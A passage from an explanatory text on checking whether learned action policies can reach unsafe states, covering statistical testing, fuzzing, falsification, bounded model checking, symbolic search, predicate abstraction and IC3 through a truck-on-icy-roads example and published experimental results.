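Suppose, as before, that one hill crossing in ten causes a slide and that steering out of a slide fails half the time. The hill policy then puts the truck in the ditch in 5 percent of runs. On average the first crash comes in the twentieth run, but a tester who tries 50 runs still has about a 7.7 percent chance (0.95<sup>50</sup>) of seeing no crash.

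A non-deterministic model contains no probabilities, so the tester has to supply them. If both outcomes of every uncertain action are equally likely, the hill policy fails in 25 percent of runs, and the chance that none of 50 runs fails is below one in a million. To find out only whether a crash is possible, the tester can choose any probabilities that make crashes frequent, but estimating how often the truck will crash requires the real probabilities.

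### What clean runs are worth

If a policy fails with probability *p* in each run, *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 299, this is about 0.0495. So if the failure rate were 1 percent or more, the chance of 299 clean runs would be less than 5 percent. Testers therefore say that the runs support a failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. This confidence level is not the probability that the rate is below 1 percent, which also depends on how plausible different failure rates were before the test.

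Claiming with confidence 1 − δ that the rate of unsafe runs is below ε requires *n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) sampled runs, none of which reaches an unsafe state. At 95 percent confidence, this is roughly 3/ε runs.

| Failure rate below | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

The main attraction of this method is that the formula doesn't include the size of the model, so a policy for a problem with 10<sup>45</sup> states needs no more runs than one for the truck problem.

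The result holds only for the distribution of starting states and outcomes that the tester sampled. Suppose the tester simulates summer weather, in which the hill causes a slide once in 1,000 crossings. The hill policy then fails in 0.05 percent of runs, and the probability of seeing no failures in 299 runs is 0.86. If there are none, the tester correctly concludes that the policy fails in fewer than 1 percent of summer trips. In winter, when one crossing in ten causes a slide, the policy fails in 5 percent of trips.

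In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) put this kind of test inside a training loop. Each scenario consists of a starting state, drawn uniformly from some region, and a random sequence of disturbances. They train a neural controller on a finite set of scenarios, then test it on newly sampled ones. If the controller breaks a safety constraint in a new scenario, they add that scenario to the training set and resume training. Once sampling finds no violation, they enlarge the region and repeat the process.

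The final controller comes with a region and a certificate. The certificate guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that the probability of a random scenario from this region breaking a constraint or earning less than a stated reward is at most ε. This guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps.

In simulation, the statistically guaranteed regions were 6.14 times as large as mathematically certified ones for a cart balancing a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor drone. The statistical guarantee is weaker, though, because it allows a fraction ε of scenarios to fail, while a mathematical certificate covers every state in its region if the modelling assumptions hold. Curcio and colleagues also tested the controllers on a real cart and drone and found them more robust than the alternatives.

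A developer who repeatedly tests and repairs a policy needs a stricter confidence level in each round than a single test would require. A policy that fails in 1 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 299 runs. If the developer tests ten such policies one after another, each with fresh runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent.

### Steering the outcomes towards danger

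Most runs generated by random simulation never reach an unsafe state. Fuzzing is a software testing method that automatically generates large numbers of test inputs, and Jain and colleagues adapted it to policies by letting the search select the outcome of each action. The policy still selects every action, so any run the search finds is one the policy could produce.

To choose well, the search needs an estimate of how far a state is from being unsafe. Jain and colleagues use a simple one for unsafety conditions built from linear constraints Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *b*. The distance for each constraint is 0 if the state satisfies it and |Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*| otherwise. They add these distances when the condition requires several constraints at once, and take the smallest when any one of them is enough.

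In a simplified version of their truck problem, the truck drives along a line from 0 to 20, and a state is unsafe if the truck's position is at most −1 or at least 21. At position 17 the distances are |17 − (−1)| = 18 and |17 − 21| = 4, so the estimate is the smaller of these, 4. The estimate ignores speed, although a truck moving at speed 5 at position 17 is in far more danger than one parked there.

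Suppose the truck is at position 17 with speed 2 and the policy brakes. If braking works, the speed drops to 1 and the truck moves to 18, at distance 3. If braking fails, the truck moves to 19, at distance 2. The search selects the failure because its distance is smaller. The policy brakes again, and a second failure takes the truck to 21, past the end of the line. If braking fails once in 100 attempts, only about 2 in 10,000 ordinary simulations from this state would end in a crash, while the biased search finds one at the first attempt.

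The full procedure repeats the following steps from a randomly chosen starting state:

1. List the states that the policy can reach in one step. If one of them is unsafe, add the path to it and stop.
2. If several states tie for the smallest distance, look one step further along the policy graph. Continue until one state is uniquely closest, an unsafe state turns up, nothing is left to explore, or the search reaches its depth limit.
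3. Choose one of the states found, add the path to it and continue from there.

Jain and colleagues tried two rules for the choice in step 3. The greedy rule takes the closest state in the last layer. The weighted rule draws a state from all those seen during the lookahead, with probability proportional to e<sup>−*h*</sup>, where *h* is the distance. For the first braking decision above, the weights are e<sup>−2</sup> and e<sup>−3</sup>, so the search picks the failed brake with probability 0.73.

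The road example shows how lookahead can help and how the distance estimate can mislead. Suppose the places are numbered depot 0, junction 1, valley road 2, slide 3, ditch 4 and town 5. The unsafe condition is then *place* = 4, which means both *place* ≤ 4 and *place* ≥ 4. When the hill policy leaves the junction, the slide and the town are each at distance 1 from this condition. Because they tie, the search looks a second step ahead and finds the ditch.

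If the ditch is number 5 and the town number 4, however, the town is at distance 1 and the slide at distance 2. There is no tie, so the search doesn't look further. The greedy rule always sends the truck to the town, so it never finds the crash, even with unlimited lookahead. The weighted rule still picks the slide with probability 0.27, and from there one step of lookahead finds the ditch. Subtraction is a sensible measure of danger for positions on a line, but not for place numbers.

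### How much the bias helps

Jain and colleagues tested this search on 13 families of problems: two versions each of block-stacking and the sliding-tile puzzle, the Airbus logistics problem, four versions of the truck on a line, and four control problems, such as balancing a pole. They ran each of five configurations 1,000 times on each problem. Three configurations used one-step lookahead and chose outcomes uniformly, greedily or by weight, and the other two used unlimited lookahead and chose greedily or by weight.

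The four control problems are deterministic, so there were no outcomes to choose and all five configurations behaved identically. In block-stacking, no configuration found an unsafe run. The distance estimate helped in the remaining seven families, where Jain and colleagues report that the bias found "many more" unsafe runs than uniform sampling. They chart the counts for each family but don't give an overall ratio.

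Unlimited lookahead found the most unsafe runs but had by far the largest overhead. Even so, 1,000 executions took less than 3,000 seconds on every family, an average of under three seconds each. The weighted and greedy rules differed mainly when the search looked only one step ahead. With deeper lookahead, the distances are more informative, so randomness helps less. Jain and colleagues used the greedy rule with unlimited lookahead to produce the unsafe runs for the rest of their study.

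The policies for the truck and control problems were deliberately chosen to be unsafe, so there were unsafe runs to find. The block-stacking policies came from earlier work. They may be safe, or their unsafe runs may be too rare or too well hidden for any of the five configurations to find. The 1,000 uniform runs are evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent when all outcomes are equally likely. The other 4,000 runs give no such bound, because the search did not draw their outcomes from a fixed distribution of practical interest. For the same reason, a biased search that often finds crashes shows that they are possible, but not how often they would happen in use.

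### Searching over the starting conditions

In a deterministic problem, only the starting conditions can vary. Most fuzzers for reinforcement learning therefore change the set-up of a simulation, such as the terrain, the weather or the positions of other vehicles. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Kang, You and colleagues compared five such methods with random testing in three environments. They first ran each agent on 1,000 random set-ups to make sure it did not fail too easily.

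| Environment | Numbers describing a set-up | Failure rate on random set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Car rocking its way out of a valley | 2 | 1.1% |
| Two-legged robot on rough ground | 15 | 1.6% |
| Car in simulated city traffic | 66 | 7.2% |

Random testing did better than many of the specialised methods on the simple tasks, but guidance became more important in the complex environments. Across all three, the fuzzer MDPFuzz found failures most effectively, but they tended to resemble each other. SeqDivFuzz, which stops a simulation early if it looks too similar to previous ones, found a wider variety of failures.

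MDPFuzz keeps a pool of set-ups and makes small changes to them. A changed set-up joins the pool if it exposes a weakness in the agent or if the resulting sequence of states looks unfamiliar. Judging unfamiliarity is slow because a run of *M* states requires 1 + 2*M* probability-density calculations, or 601 for 300 states, according to *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025). In that study, a version without the unfamiliarity check found more failures than the full method. Together with the results of Kang and colleagues, this suggests that much of MDPFuzz's success comes from quickly trying many variations of promising set-ups.

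The agents in this comparison all fail often enough for random testing to find a failure within about 100 runs on average. A method that works well on them may do no better than random testing on agents that fail once in a million runs.

The definition of failure also differs from the definition of safety used here. The car in the valley "crashes" if it misses a 200-step deadline for getting out. Some set-ups may be impossible for any driver, so Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second, independently trained agent succeeds in the same set-up. This excludes impossible cases, but also any real failures that the two agents share. It is a rough check on whether a failure was avoidable, which Schmalz and Jain determine exactly by searching the model.

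### Combining a search with a model checker

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) uses a model checker to decide where to search for a counterexample to a safety claim, a deliberate search called falsification. Using recorded runs of the policy, the method groups similar states into clusters, estimates how often the policy moves between them, and gives the resulting graph to the model checker Storm. Storm then checks whether the policy has at least a required probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe cluster.

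If Storm reports no violation, one may still be missing from the records, so the search begins. It starts from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk and follows the policy from there. The search uses five neural networks to estimate how familiar each state is, and strong disagreement among them indicates that the records contain little like it. If a state looks too familiar, the search shifts it towards states where the policy's value estimates are inconsistent. The search reports a violation when a learned estimate of future safety costs exceeds a threshold.

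Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks and on insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient, whose glucose level had to stay between 65 and 105 mg/dL. Limited to 100 simulated episodes, the method found more violations than a search guided by uncertainty alone or by risk alone, and the violations were less like the recorded runs.

These violations are weaker evidence than the runs Jain and colleagues produce. A high risk estimate only predicts a crash. Shifting a state mid-simulation also breaks the chain of transitions, so the policy may be unable to reach the new state from a permitted starting state. Storm's counterexamples have a similar weakness, because a path between clusters can join pieces of different runs that never occur together. A tester should replay each reported violation from a permitted starting state before calling the policy unsafe.

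Le and colleagues also state a guarantee: if an unsafe run exists, the method fails to detect it with probability at most δ. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a cluster already marked as high-risk.
- The risk estimate is within a fixed error of the true value for every state and action.
- The networks recognise unfamiliar situations, except with probability δ.

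The first two assumptions concern every unsafe run and every state, including those missing from the records, so checking them is about as hard as verifying the policy. The argument also requires the tester to search every suspicious region, which 100 episodes cannot ensure in a continuous space. The sampling certificate of Curcio and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee, since it allows some failures, but it depends mainly on drawing scenarios independently from the stated distribution, which a tester can arrange.

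### Can testing ever show that a policy is safe?

Marzari and colleagues object that testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. If steering out of a slide fails once in a million attempts, and a slide happens on every tenth crossing, the hill policy crashes once in ten million trips. A test of three million simulated trips would find no crash about three times in four, even though the policy is unsafe by definition.

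Whether the clean campaign is good enough depends on how much the policy will be used. For one truck that makes a few thousand trips in its lifetime, a failure rate below one in a million may be acceptable. A fleet that makes 100 million trips should expect about ten crashes. Generally, *n* clean runs are weak evidence of safety over many more than *n* trips.

A biased search can find rare outcomes that random sampling would miss, because it doesn't wait for them to occur by chance. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues assume that their fuzzer can generate every run with nonzero probability. Under that assumption, a search repeated forever eventually finds any unsafe run, but the tester can never stop and declare the policy safe. In one of their benchmarks, verification found unsafe runs that fuzzing had missed.

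Testing proves safety when it covers everything that can happen. In the deterministic racing-car problem from the first section, one run from each of the 1,000 starting states is enough, provided each run continues until it ends or repeats a state.

Even when outcomes are random, a single run can sometimes cover every state and transition the policy can produce. This happens if the truck follows the valley policy and the traffic holds it up once. A tester who has the transition function can confirm that no other outcome is possible, which proves the policy safe. A tester who has only a simulator cannot confirm this, because they cannot distinguish an impossible outcome from one that has not occurred yet.

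## Proving that no unsafe state can be reached

A safety proof has to cover every run of a policy, including runs that never end, so a verifier usually can't check them one at a time. Two methods work with sets of states instead. Symbolic search computes exactly which states the policy can reach. Policy predicate abstraction sorts states into groups and searches the graph of groups, which is usually much smaller. Searching to a fixed depth is simpler but rarely proves safety.

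### Searching to a fixed depth

Given a policy, a model and a number *k*, a bounded search either finds an unsafe run of at most *k* steps or establishes that there is none. The hill policy needs three steps to put the truck in the ditch. After two steps the truck is in the town or in a slide, so a search to depth two finds no unsafe run. It also finds none for the valley policy, which is safe.

A bounded search can prove that no unsafe state is reachable if the bound is large enough. The shortest unsafe run never visits a state twice, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. The road example has six states, so this run would have at most five steps, and a search to depth five that finds no unsafe state is a proof. With a fuel gauge and ten packages added, the same argument gives a bound of about 169 billion steps.

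Bounded model checking writes a run of a fixed length as one logical formula, with a separate copy of the state variables for each step. Constraints link each copy to the next according to the model and the policy. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula that can include arithmetic, then finds an unsafe run of that length or shows that none exists. The drawback is that the formula needs a copy of the policy for every step. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, a ten-step formula encodes 1,280 hidden neurons.

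In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues tried this on neural policies with two hidden layers, allowing 12 hours and four gigabytes of memory per policy. In the block-stacking and sliding-tile problems, extra "cost" variables count failed moves. Policies that take these variables as input are called cost-aware, and the others cost-ignoring. The table gives the largest number of steps the solver checked completely.

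| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Six blocks, cost-aware | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Eight blocks, cost-ignoring | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Sliding tiles, cost-ignoring | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Packages over a bridge | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The method did find some short unsafe runs. For the smallest racing-car network, it found a three-step run in 37 seconds. In the package problem, the search took much longer on a larger network. Finding a one-step unsafe run took 57 seconds for the smallest network and nearly six hours for the next larger one.

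Schilling, Lukina and colleagues show in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that verifying decision-tree policies in continuous time is undecidable, even for systems with the simplest dynamics. With a finite time horizon, the problem is decidable and PSPACE-complete.

### Symbolic search

Symbolic search also proceeds step by step, but it processes all states at a given depth together and stops automatically when it finds no new states. Schubert and Höller apply it to tree-ensemble policies.

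The method depends on storing sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of a state, always in the same order, that ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". It merges identical parts and leaves out any question whose answer makes no difference. In the truck model with fuel and packages, the truck's place takes 3 bits, the fuel level 7 and each package 3, for a total of 40 bits. The set "the truck is at the junction" contains about 28 billion states, but its diagram needs only three questions, one for each bit of the place.

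Some sets have no small diagram, and others have one only if it tests the bits in a suitable order. For example, a diagram for the set of states in which two numbers are equal stays small if it alternates between the bits of the two numbers. If it tests all the bits of one number first, it needs a separate branch for every value of that number, so its size doubles with each extra bit.

The search takes the model, the policy and the starting, unsafety and goal conditions, and proceeds as follows:

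1. Start with the set of all permitted starting states. This is the first frontier.
2. If the frontier contains an unsafe state, stop. The policy is unsafe, and the stored frontiers are enough to reconstruct a run.
3. Remove the goal states from the frontier, because runs end there.
4. Split the frontier by the action that the policy selects.
5. For each part, compute all possible next states under that action.
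6. Discard the states that earlier rounds have already reached. If none remain, stop, because the policy is safe. Otherwise the remaining states are the new frontier, and the search returns to step 2.

The paper's pseudocode compares each frontier only with the previous one, so it would never terminate on a policy that alternates between two states. The steps above therefore compare each frontier with every state reached so far.

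On the road example, the search finds these new states in each round:

| Round | Hill policy | Valley policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | depot | depot |
| 1 | junction | junction |
| 2 | town, slide | valley road |
| 3 | ditch, so the policy is unsafe | town |
| 4 | | none, so the policy is safe |

A search to depth two ends after the third row, when the results for the two policies are still the same. The full search continues until it determines whether the policy is safe. If the policy is safe, the states reached form an inductive invariant. Four rounds of the search cover all runs of the valley policy, even though there are infinitely many.

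The number of rounds depends on how many steps the policy needs to reach its most distant state, not on how many states there are. In Schubert and Höller's experiments, the four-block problems took between 124 and 166 rounds, far beyond the depths that bounded model checking reached for neural policies.

### Turning a tree ensemble into diagrams

Step 4 requires a diagram for each action, representing the states in which the policy selects it. Evaluating the policy in every state would take far too long. With a tree ensemble, one evaluation per combination of leaves is enough, because all states in the same combination get the same scores.

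One encoding works through these combinations directly. It goes down the trees while tracking the box of states that satisfy all the comparisons so far, and drops a branch when the box becomes empty. When it has reached a leaf in every tree, it adds up the scores and assigns the box to the winning action. Twenty trees of depth eight can have up to 10<sup>48</sup> combinations of leaves, so stopping early is important even though most combinations are contradictory. In an example from Schubert and Höller, one action leads another by 10 to −3 with two trees left. Those trees can reduce the lead of 13 by at most 7 and 5, so the first action wins throughout the box and the rest of both trees can be skipped.

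The other encoding uses algebraic decision diagrams, which work like binary ones but can end in any value. It converts each tree into a diagram that ends in lists of scores, adds the diagrams together, and replaces each list with its highest-scoring action. The sum can contain very many different lists, and this encoding ran out of memory on several policies.

Much of that work concerns states the policy never enters. In each round, the search only needs the policy's choices for states in the current frontier. Schubert and Höller therefore simplify each tree's diagram before adding it to the others, letting it return any value for states outside the frontier. For example, if the truck is at the junction in every frontier state, the diagrams no longer need to test its location. The simplified diagrams are usually much easier to add, but the search has to repeat the conversion in every round.

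### Running times for tree ensembles

Schubert and Höller tested these encodings on 30 tree-ensemble policies and compared them with policy predicate abstraction, again with limits of 12 hours and four gigabytes. The table shows nine of the policies, with times in seconds and a dash where a method gave no answer. For the approach that encodes the whole policy first, the table reports the best result from eight settings, so the comparison favors that approach.

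| Problem | Trees | Depth limit | Whole policy first | Frontier only | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks, cost-aware | 20 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Six blocks, cost-aware | 20 | 8 | – | 138 | 3,153 |
| Six blocks, cost-aware | 10 | 10 | 430 | 12 | 2,118 |
| Eight blocks, cost-aware | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | – |
| Eight blocks, cost-aware | 20 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Eight blocks, cost-ignoring | 30 | 8 | – | 1,459 | 12,140 |
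| Eight blocks, cost-ignoring | 30 | 15 | 4,339 | – | – |
| Packages over a bridge | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1,075 |
| Packages over a bridge | 20 | 15 | 3,472 | – | – |

Encoding only the frontier settled 27 of the 30 policies and predicate abstraction settled 26, so the main difference was speed. The repeated conversion adds about a second overall on small problems but can save hours on larger ones.

Two of the policies, one for eight blocks and one for the package problem, were verified only by the slower encodings. They are the only policies in the set with at least 20 trees and a depth limit of 15. The encoding that succeeded on them probably did so because it goes through the boxes one by one and never builds the sum of all the trees.

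A search that runs out of time or memory can still rule out unsafe paths up to a certain length. For the one eight-block policy that remains undecided, the search showed that no unsafe path of up to 28 steps exists. The searches for the other three eight-block policies took 38, 74 and 79 rounds to finish, so this one may have been far from done.

### Policy predicate abstraction

Symbolic search needs a diagram of the policy's choices, and no one built one for a neural network in these experiments. Policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs only a solver that can reason about one decision at a time.

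A predicate is a condition on a state, such as "the truck is in the ditch" or *x* ≥ *y*. Two states belong to the same group if each chosen predicate has the same truth value in both. An arrow labelled *a* leads from group *A* to group *B* if some state *s* in *A* has π(*s*) = *a* and T(*s*, *a*) contains a state in *B*. The method builds the part of this graph reachable from groups containing starting states. If no group in that part contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

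The solver decides whether each arrow exists. Vinzent and colleagues give an example with two variables, *x* and *y*, that range from 0 to 5, and one predicate, *x* ≥ *y*. An action applies when *x* ≥ *y* and lowers *x* by 1. It can lead from the group of states where the predicate is true to the group where it is false, since *x* = *y* = 1 becomes *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The solver must also check that the policy selects the action in a state where this happens, so the query includes a copy of the network. No query needs more than one copy, however long the runs are.

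The valley policy can be completed with "steer" as its entry for the slide. The predicate "in the ditch", used alone, divides the states into two groups, the ditch and everything else. The second group contains the slide, where steering may put the truck in the ditch, so an arrow leads from the second group to the first. The second group also contains the depot, where the truck starts, so the graph has a path from the start to an unsafe state. This is a false alarm, because the truck never slides under this policy.

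False alarms happen because a path through the groups can enter a group at one state and leave it from another. But a real unsafe run always appears in the graph as a path to a group with an unsafe state, because each step of the run takes the truck from one state to another, and by definition there is an arrow between their groups.

If we add the predicate "in a slide", the groups are the slide, the ditch, and the other four places. Under the valley policy, no arrow leaves the group of four, which proves the policy safe. Under the hill policy, one arrow leads from the group of four to the slide and another from the slide to the ditch, so the alarm correctly remains.

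### Refining the groups automatically

In 2022, people chose the predicates by hand. A year later, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique in which each false alarm provides the next predicates. It starts with no predicates and repeats the following steps:

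1. Search the graph of groups for a path to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Ignore the policy and check whether the model allows the same sequence of steps from any real starting state. If not, find the first condition that fails, add it as a predicate, and start again.
3. If the model allows the sequence, take one real run that follows it and evaluate the policy in each state. If the policy selects every action in the run, the policy is unsafe.
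4. Otherwise, add predicates that separate the state where the policy first chose differently from the state that made the solver accept the arrow, and start again.

For the valley policy, this takes three rounds.

| Round | Predicates | Alarm | Reason it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the depot and the ditch are in the same group | the truck does not start in the ditch |
| 2 | in the ditch | steer | the truck cannot steer at the depot |
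| 3 | in the ditch, in a slide | none | |

The first two rounds are the same for the hill policy. In the third, the alarm is "hill, steer". This alarm is false because the truck can't take the hill from the depot, so "at the junction" becomes a predicate. In the fourth round, the alarm is "drive, hill, steer", which is a real run.

When a condition fails partway through a path, the new predicates must also describe what has to be true earlier. If a step lowers *x* by 1 and *x* must be at least 3 afterwards, it must be at least 4 before the step, a requirement called the weakest precondition. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann compute it for every earlier step on the path, so that the refined groups reflect the condition from the start.

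### False alarms from the policy's own choices

The alarms so far were false because the sequence of steps was impossible in the model. With a learned policy, an alarm may also be false because the policy would choose a different action at some step, even if the model allows the whole sequence.

The small network described earlier takes the hill when the amount of ice, *x*, is below 5. Suppose the ice stays the same during a trip, the truck starts only when *x* is at least 6, and the policy steers in a slide. The truck then always takes the valley. If the predicates distinguish all the places but not the amounts of ice, all states at the junction fall into one group, whatever the value of *x*. The solver finds that the policy can take the hill from this group, for instance when *x* = 2, and the search returns the path "drive, hill, steer".

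The model allows this path from a starting state with *x* = 8 because the hill road is open regardless of the ice. But when the algorithm evaluates the policy at the junction with *x* = 8, the policy takes the valley.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann propose two remedies. Witness splitting separates the actual state from the witness, which is the example state the solver found, here by adding the predicate *x* > 2. If the solver then finds the witness *x* = 4, the alarm returns and splitting adds *x* > 4. All the starting states are now in groups where the policy takes the valley, so the alarm disappears. A less lucky series of witnesses, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, would need five rounds. Concretization exclusion separates the actual state from every other state, here by adding *x* ≤ 7 and *x* ≥ 9. Because it ignores the witness, it gives no information about where the policy's choice changes.

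Step 3 checks only one real run, although a different run with the same sequence of actions might be a genuine failure. Checking all runs with that sequence at once would need a copy of the network for every step, as in bounded model checking. The algorithm is still complete for finite models, meaning that with enough time and memory it always gives the right answer. Each refinement separates at least two states from the same group, so there can be only finitely many refinements. But in the worst case every state ends up in its own group, and the abstraction is no smaller than the original model.

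### Experiments with neural policies

In the 2022 experiments, the method finished in only a few cases with the general-purpose solver Z3. Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks, was far faster, but it treats whole-number variables as real numbers. If it finds no solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it returns a fractional value such as *x* = 2.5, the algorithm runs two further queries, one with *x* ≤ 2 and one with *x* ≥ 3, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

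The number of predicates also had a large effect. With few predicates, each group is large and the solver has to analyse the network over a wide range of inputs, but the number of groups grows exponentially as predicates are added. An intermediate number usually gave the best results. In block-stacking, the method proved the policies safe as soon as the predicates captured everything except the costs. In the racing-car problem, it proved no policies safe until the predicates distinguished every state.

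Verifying a policy was sometimes faster than applying ordinary predicate abstraction to the same model without a policy. The policy's network makes each query harder, but fixing the policy also removes many transitions, which leaves fewer groups of states to explore.

The 2023 experiments covered 27 networks with the same time and memory limits. For comparison, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, an established model checker, and ran six of its methods.

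| Method | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness splitting | 14 | 6 | 7 |
| Witness splitting without heuristic search | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Concretization exclusion | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| nuXmv, all six methods combined | 0 | 6 | 21 |

The heuristic in the table directs the search for alarms toward groups whose predicates mostly agree with the unsafety condition. On one six-block network, it cut the time from about an hour to under five minutes.

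nuXmv's failure to prove anything safe is the strongest evidence in favour of a method designed for learned policies. Its results on unsafe policies were much better. It was faster than witness splitting on three of the six, by up to about 20 times. All six unsafe runs had at most four steps, which suits a bounded search. The experiments therefore give little idea of how either approach would do on failures that take 50 steps to develop.

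Splitting groups only along variables that affect the policy's decision could avoid useless predicates, such as one about fuel in the ice example, where the network ignores fuel. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues used Marabou to find which variables could change without changing the decision, and left those out. The results were inconclusive. The method added fewer predicates per refinement but needed more refinements, and on half of the 18 networks, even choosing variables and thresholds at random had a runtime within an order of magnitude of the best method's. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small to show a benefit.

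### Verifying policies that select only applicable actions

These experiments did not use applicability filtering, which complicates the solver's query. Without the filter, the policy takes the hill if the hill scores higher than every other action. With the filter, every other action must either score lower or be inapplicable, and an action is inapplicable only if the guards of all its operators fail.

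Vinzent and Hoffmann found that the way this condition is written matters a great deal. Suppose an action has ten operators, each with three conditions in its guard. Marabou accepts a choice between alternatives only as a flat list, so a single constraint saying that all ten guards fail would have to list every combination of failures, which gives 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, alternatives. Ten separate constraints, one per operator, express the same thing with three alternatives each. Vinzent and Hoffmann also remove conditions that are always true or always false within the group.

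The tests covered 27 networks with two hidden layers. In the table below, the rows for individual policies are for networks with 16 neurons per layer, and times are in seconds.

| | Filter, direct encoding | Filter, improved encoding | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks, cost-ignoring | 8,550 | 17 | 5 |
| Four blocks, cost-aware | 41,459 | 40 | 27 |
| Six blocks, cost-ignoring | no answer | 22,756 | 98 |
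| Networks settled, out of 27 | 7 | 18 | 19 |

The totals in the last two columns are close, but the results differ by problem. With the filter, the verifier settled four fewer block-stacking networks and three more sliding-tile networks. All six sliding-tile networks were unsafe with the filter, including two that the 2023 experiments had proved safe without it. In the three extra results, the verifier found the network unsafe, so they don't show that filtering makes safety proofs easier.

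### Predicate abstraction for tree ensembles

The method uses the policy only through the solver's queries, so it can handle another kind of policy with a suitable solver. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues used Veritas, which Devos, Meert and Davis developed to check properties of tree ensembles (*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, 2020). Given a box of inputs and an action, Veritas looks for the input in the box that maximizes the margin of the action's score over the best competing score. If this margin is positive, the policy selects that action somewhere in the box.

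Veritas accepts only limits on individual variables, but planning models also contain constraints between variables, such as *y* − *x* = 3. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues encode such a constraint by adding a tree for each pair of values that violates it, such as *x* = 1 and *y* = 3. The tree subtracts a penalty from the action's score at exactly those values, large enough that the action can't have the highest score there. Any solution Veritas finds therefore satisfies the constraint. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, but most constraints in these models involve only a few.

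On all but the smallest problems, Veritas was at least ten times as fast as the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi. Tree ensembles were also much easier to verify than the networks they imitated, often by orders of magnitude. For example, neither the 2023 nor the 2024 experiments determined within 12 hours whether the cost-aware six-block network with 64 neurons per layer was safe. In Schubert and Höller's comparison, predicate abstraction proved two tree ensembles for the same task safe in 3,153 and 2,118 seconds, while symbolic search took 138 and 12 seconds. These proofs apply only to the tree ensembles, even when the ensembles closely match a network.

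nuXmv was a stronger competitor here than for neural networks. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues report that their method beat it on about half of the benchmarks. On the Airbus logistics problem and one version of the package problem, some nuXmv methods were faster when the policy used applicability filtering. nuXmv's own version of explicit predicate abstraction, the closest relative of their method, ran out of memory on every problem.

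Predicate abstraction also works for some models with infinitely many states, because a finite set of predicates divides the states into a finite number of groups. The robot navigation problem mentioned earlier, for example, has real-valued distance readings. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues checked whether the robot could ever hit a wall that was *K* steps away at the start. For a safe neural policy, the verification time stayed constant as *K* increased, because the proof relied on the same simple reason at every distance. The model allows more sensor readings than the real robot could get. A safety proof therefore carries over to the robot as long as the model includes everything that can happen to it, but an unsafe run might exist only in the model.

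### IC3

IC3 is a third way to prove safety without a depth limit. *Property Directed Abstract Interpretation* (Rinetzky and Shoham, 2016) describes it as a combination of forward and backward reachability analysis in which each guides the other. IC3 maintains a series of sets of states called frames, where frame *i* contains every state reachable within *i* steps and possibly others. It then works backwards from the unsafe states and removes from the frames any states that could lead to them but that the policy can't reach.

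For the valley policy that steers in a slide, frame 0 is the depot, and each later frame starts as "not in the ditch". The slide is in frame 1 and could lead to the ditch. No step from the depot ends in a slide, so IC3 removes the slide from frame 1. The slide is also in frame 2, but no step from the remaining states of frame 1 leads to it, so IC3 removes it there too. Frames 1 and 2 are now identical, so their states form an inductive invariant and the policy is safe. For the hill policy, IC3 can't remove the slide from frame 2 because the truck can get there through the junction. Tracing this path back to the depot gives the unsafe run.

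In a large model, removing one state at a time would take far too long. If IC3 finds that a sliding truck with 37 units of fuel and three packages is unreachable, it tries to drop the fuel and the packages from the description and remove all states with a sliding truck at once. *PrIC3* (2020), which extends the algorithm to probabilistic models, notes that IC3 scales because of this generalization, though it would be correct without it.

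nuXmv includes a version of IC3, but it did not finish on any of the 27 networks in the 2023 experiments. A version for tree ensembles has done better. Cascioli and colleagues, who cite it as a 2025 manuscript in preparation, used it alongside predicate abstraction to check policies they had repaired. IC3 proved three of them safe, one for block-stacking with eight blocks and two for the Airbus problem, and predicate abstraction proved three others safe, all for trucks on icy roads. For most of the other repaired policies, verification ran out of time or memory.

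## Deciding whether the failure could have been avoided

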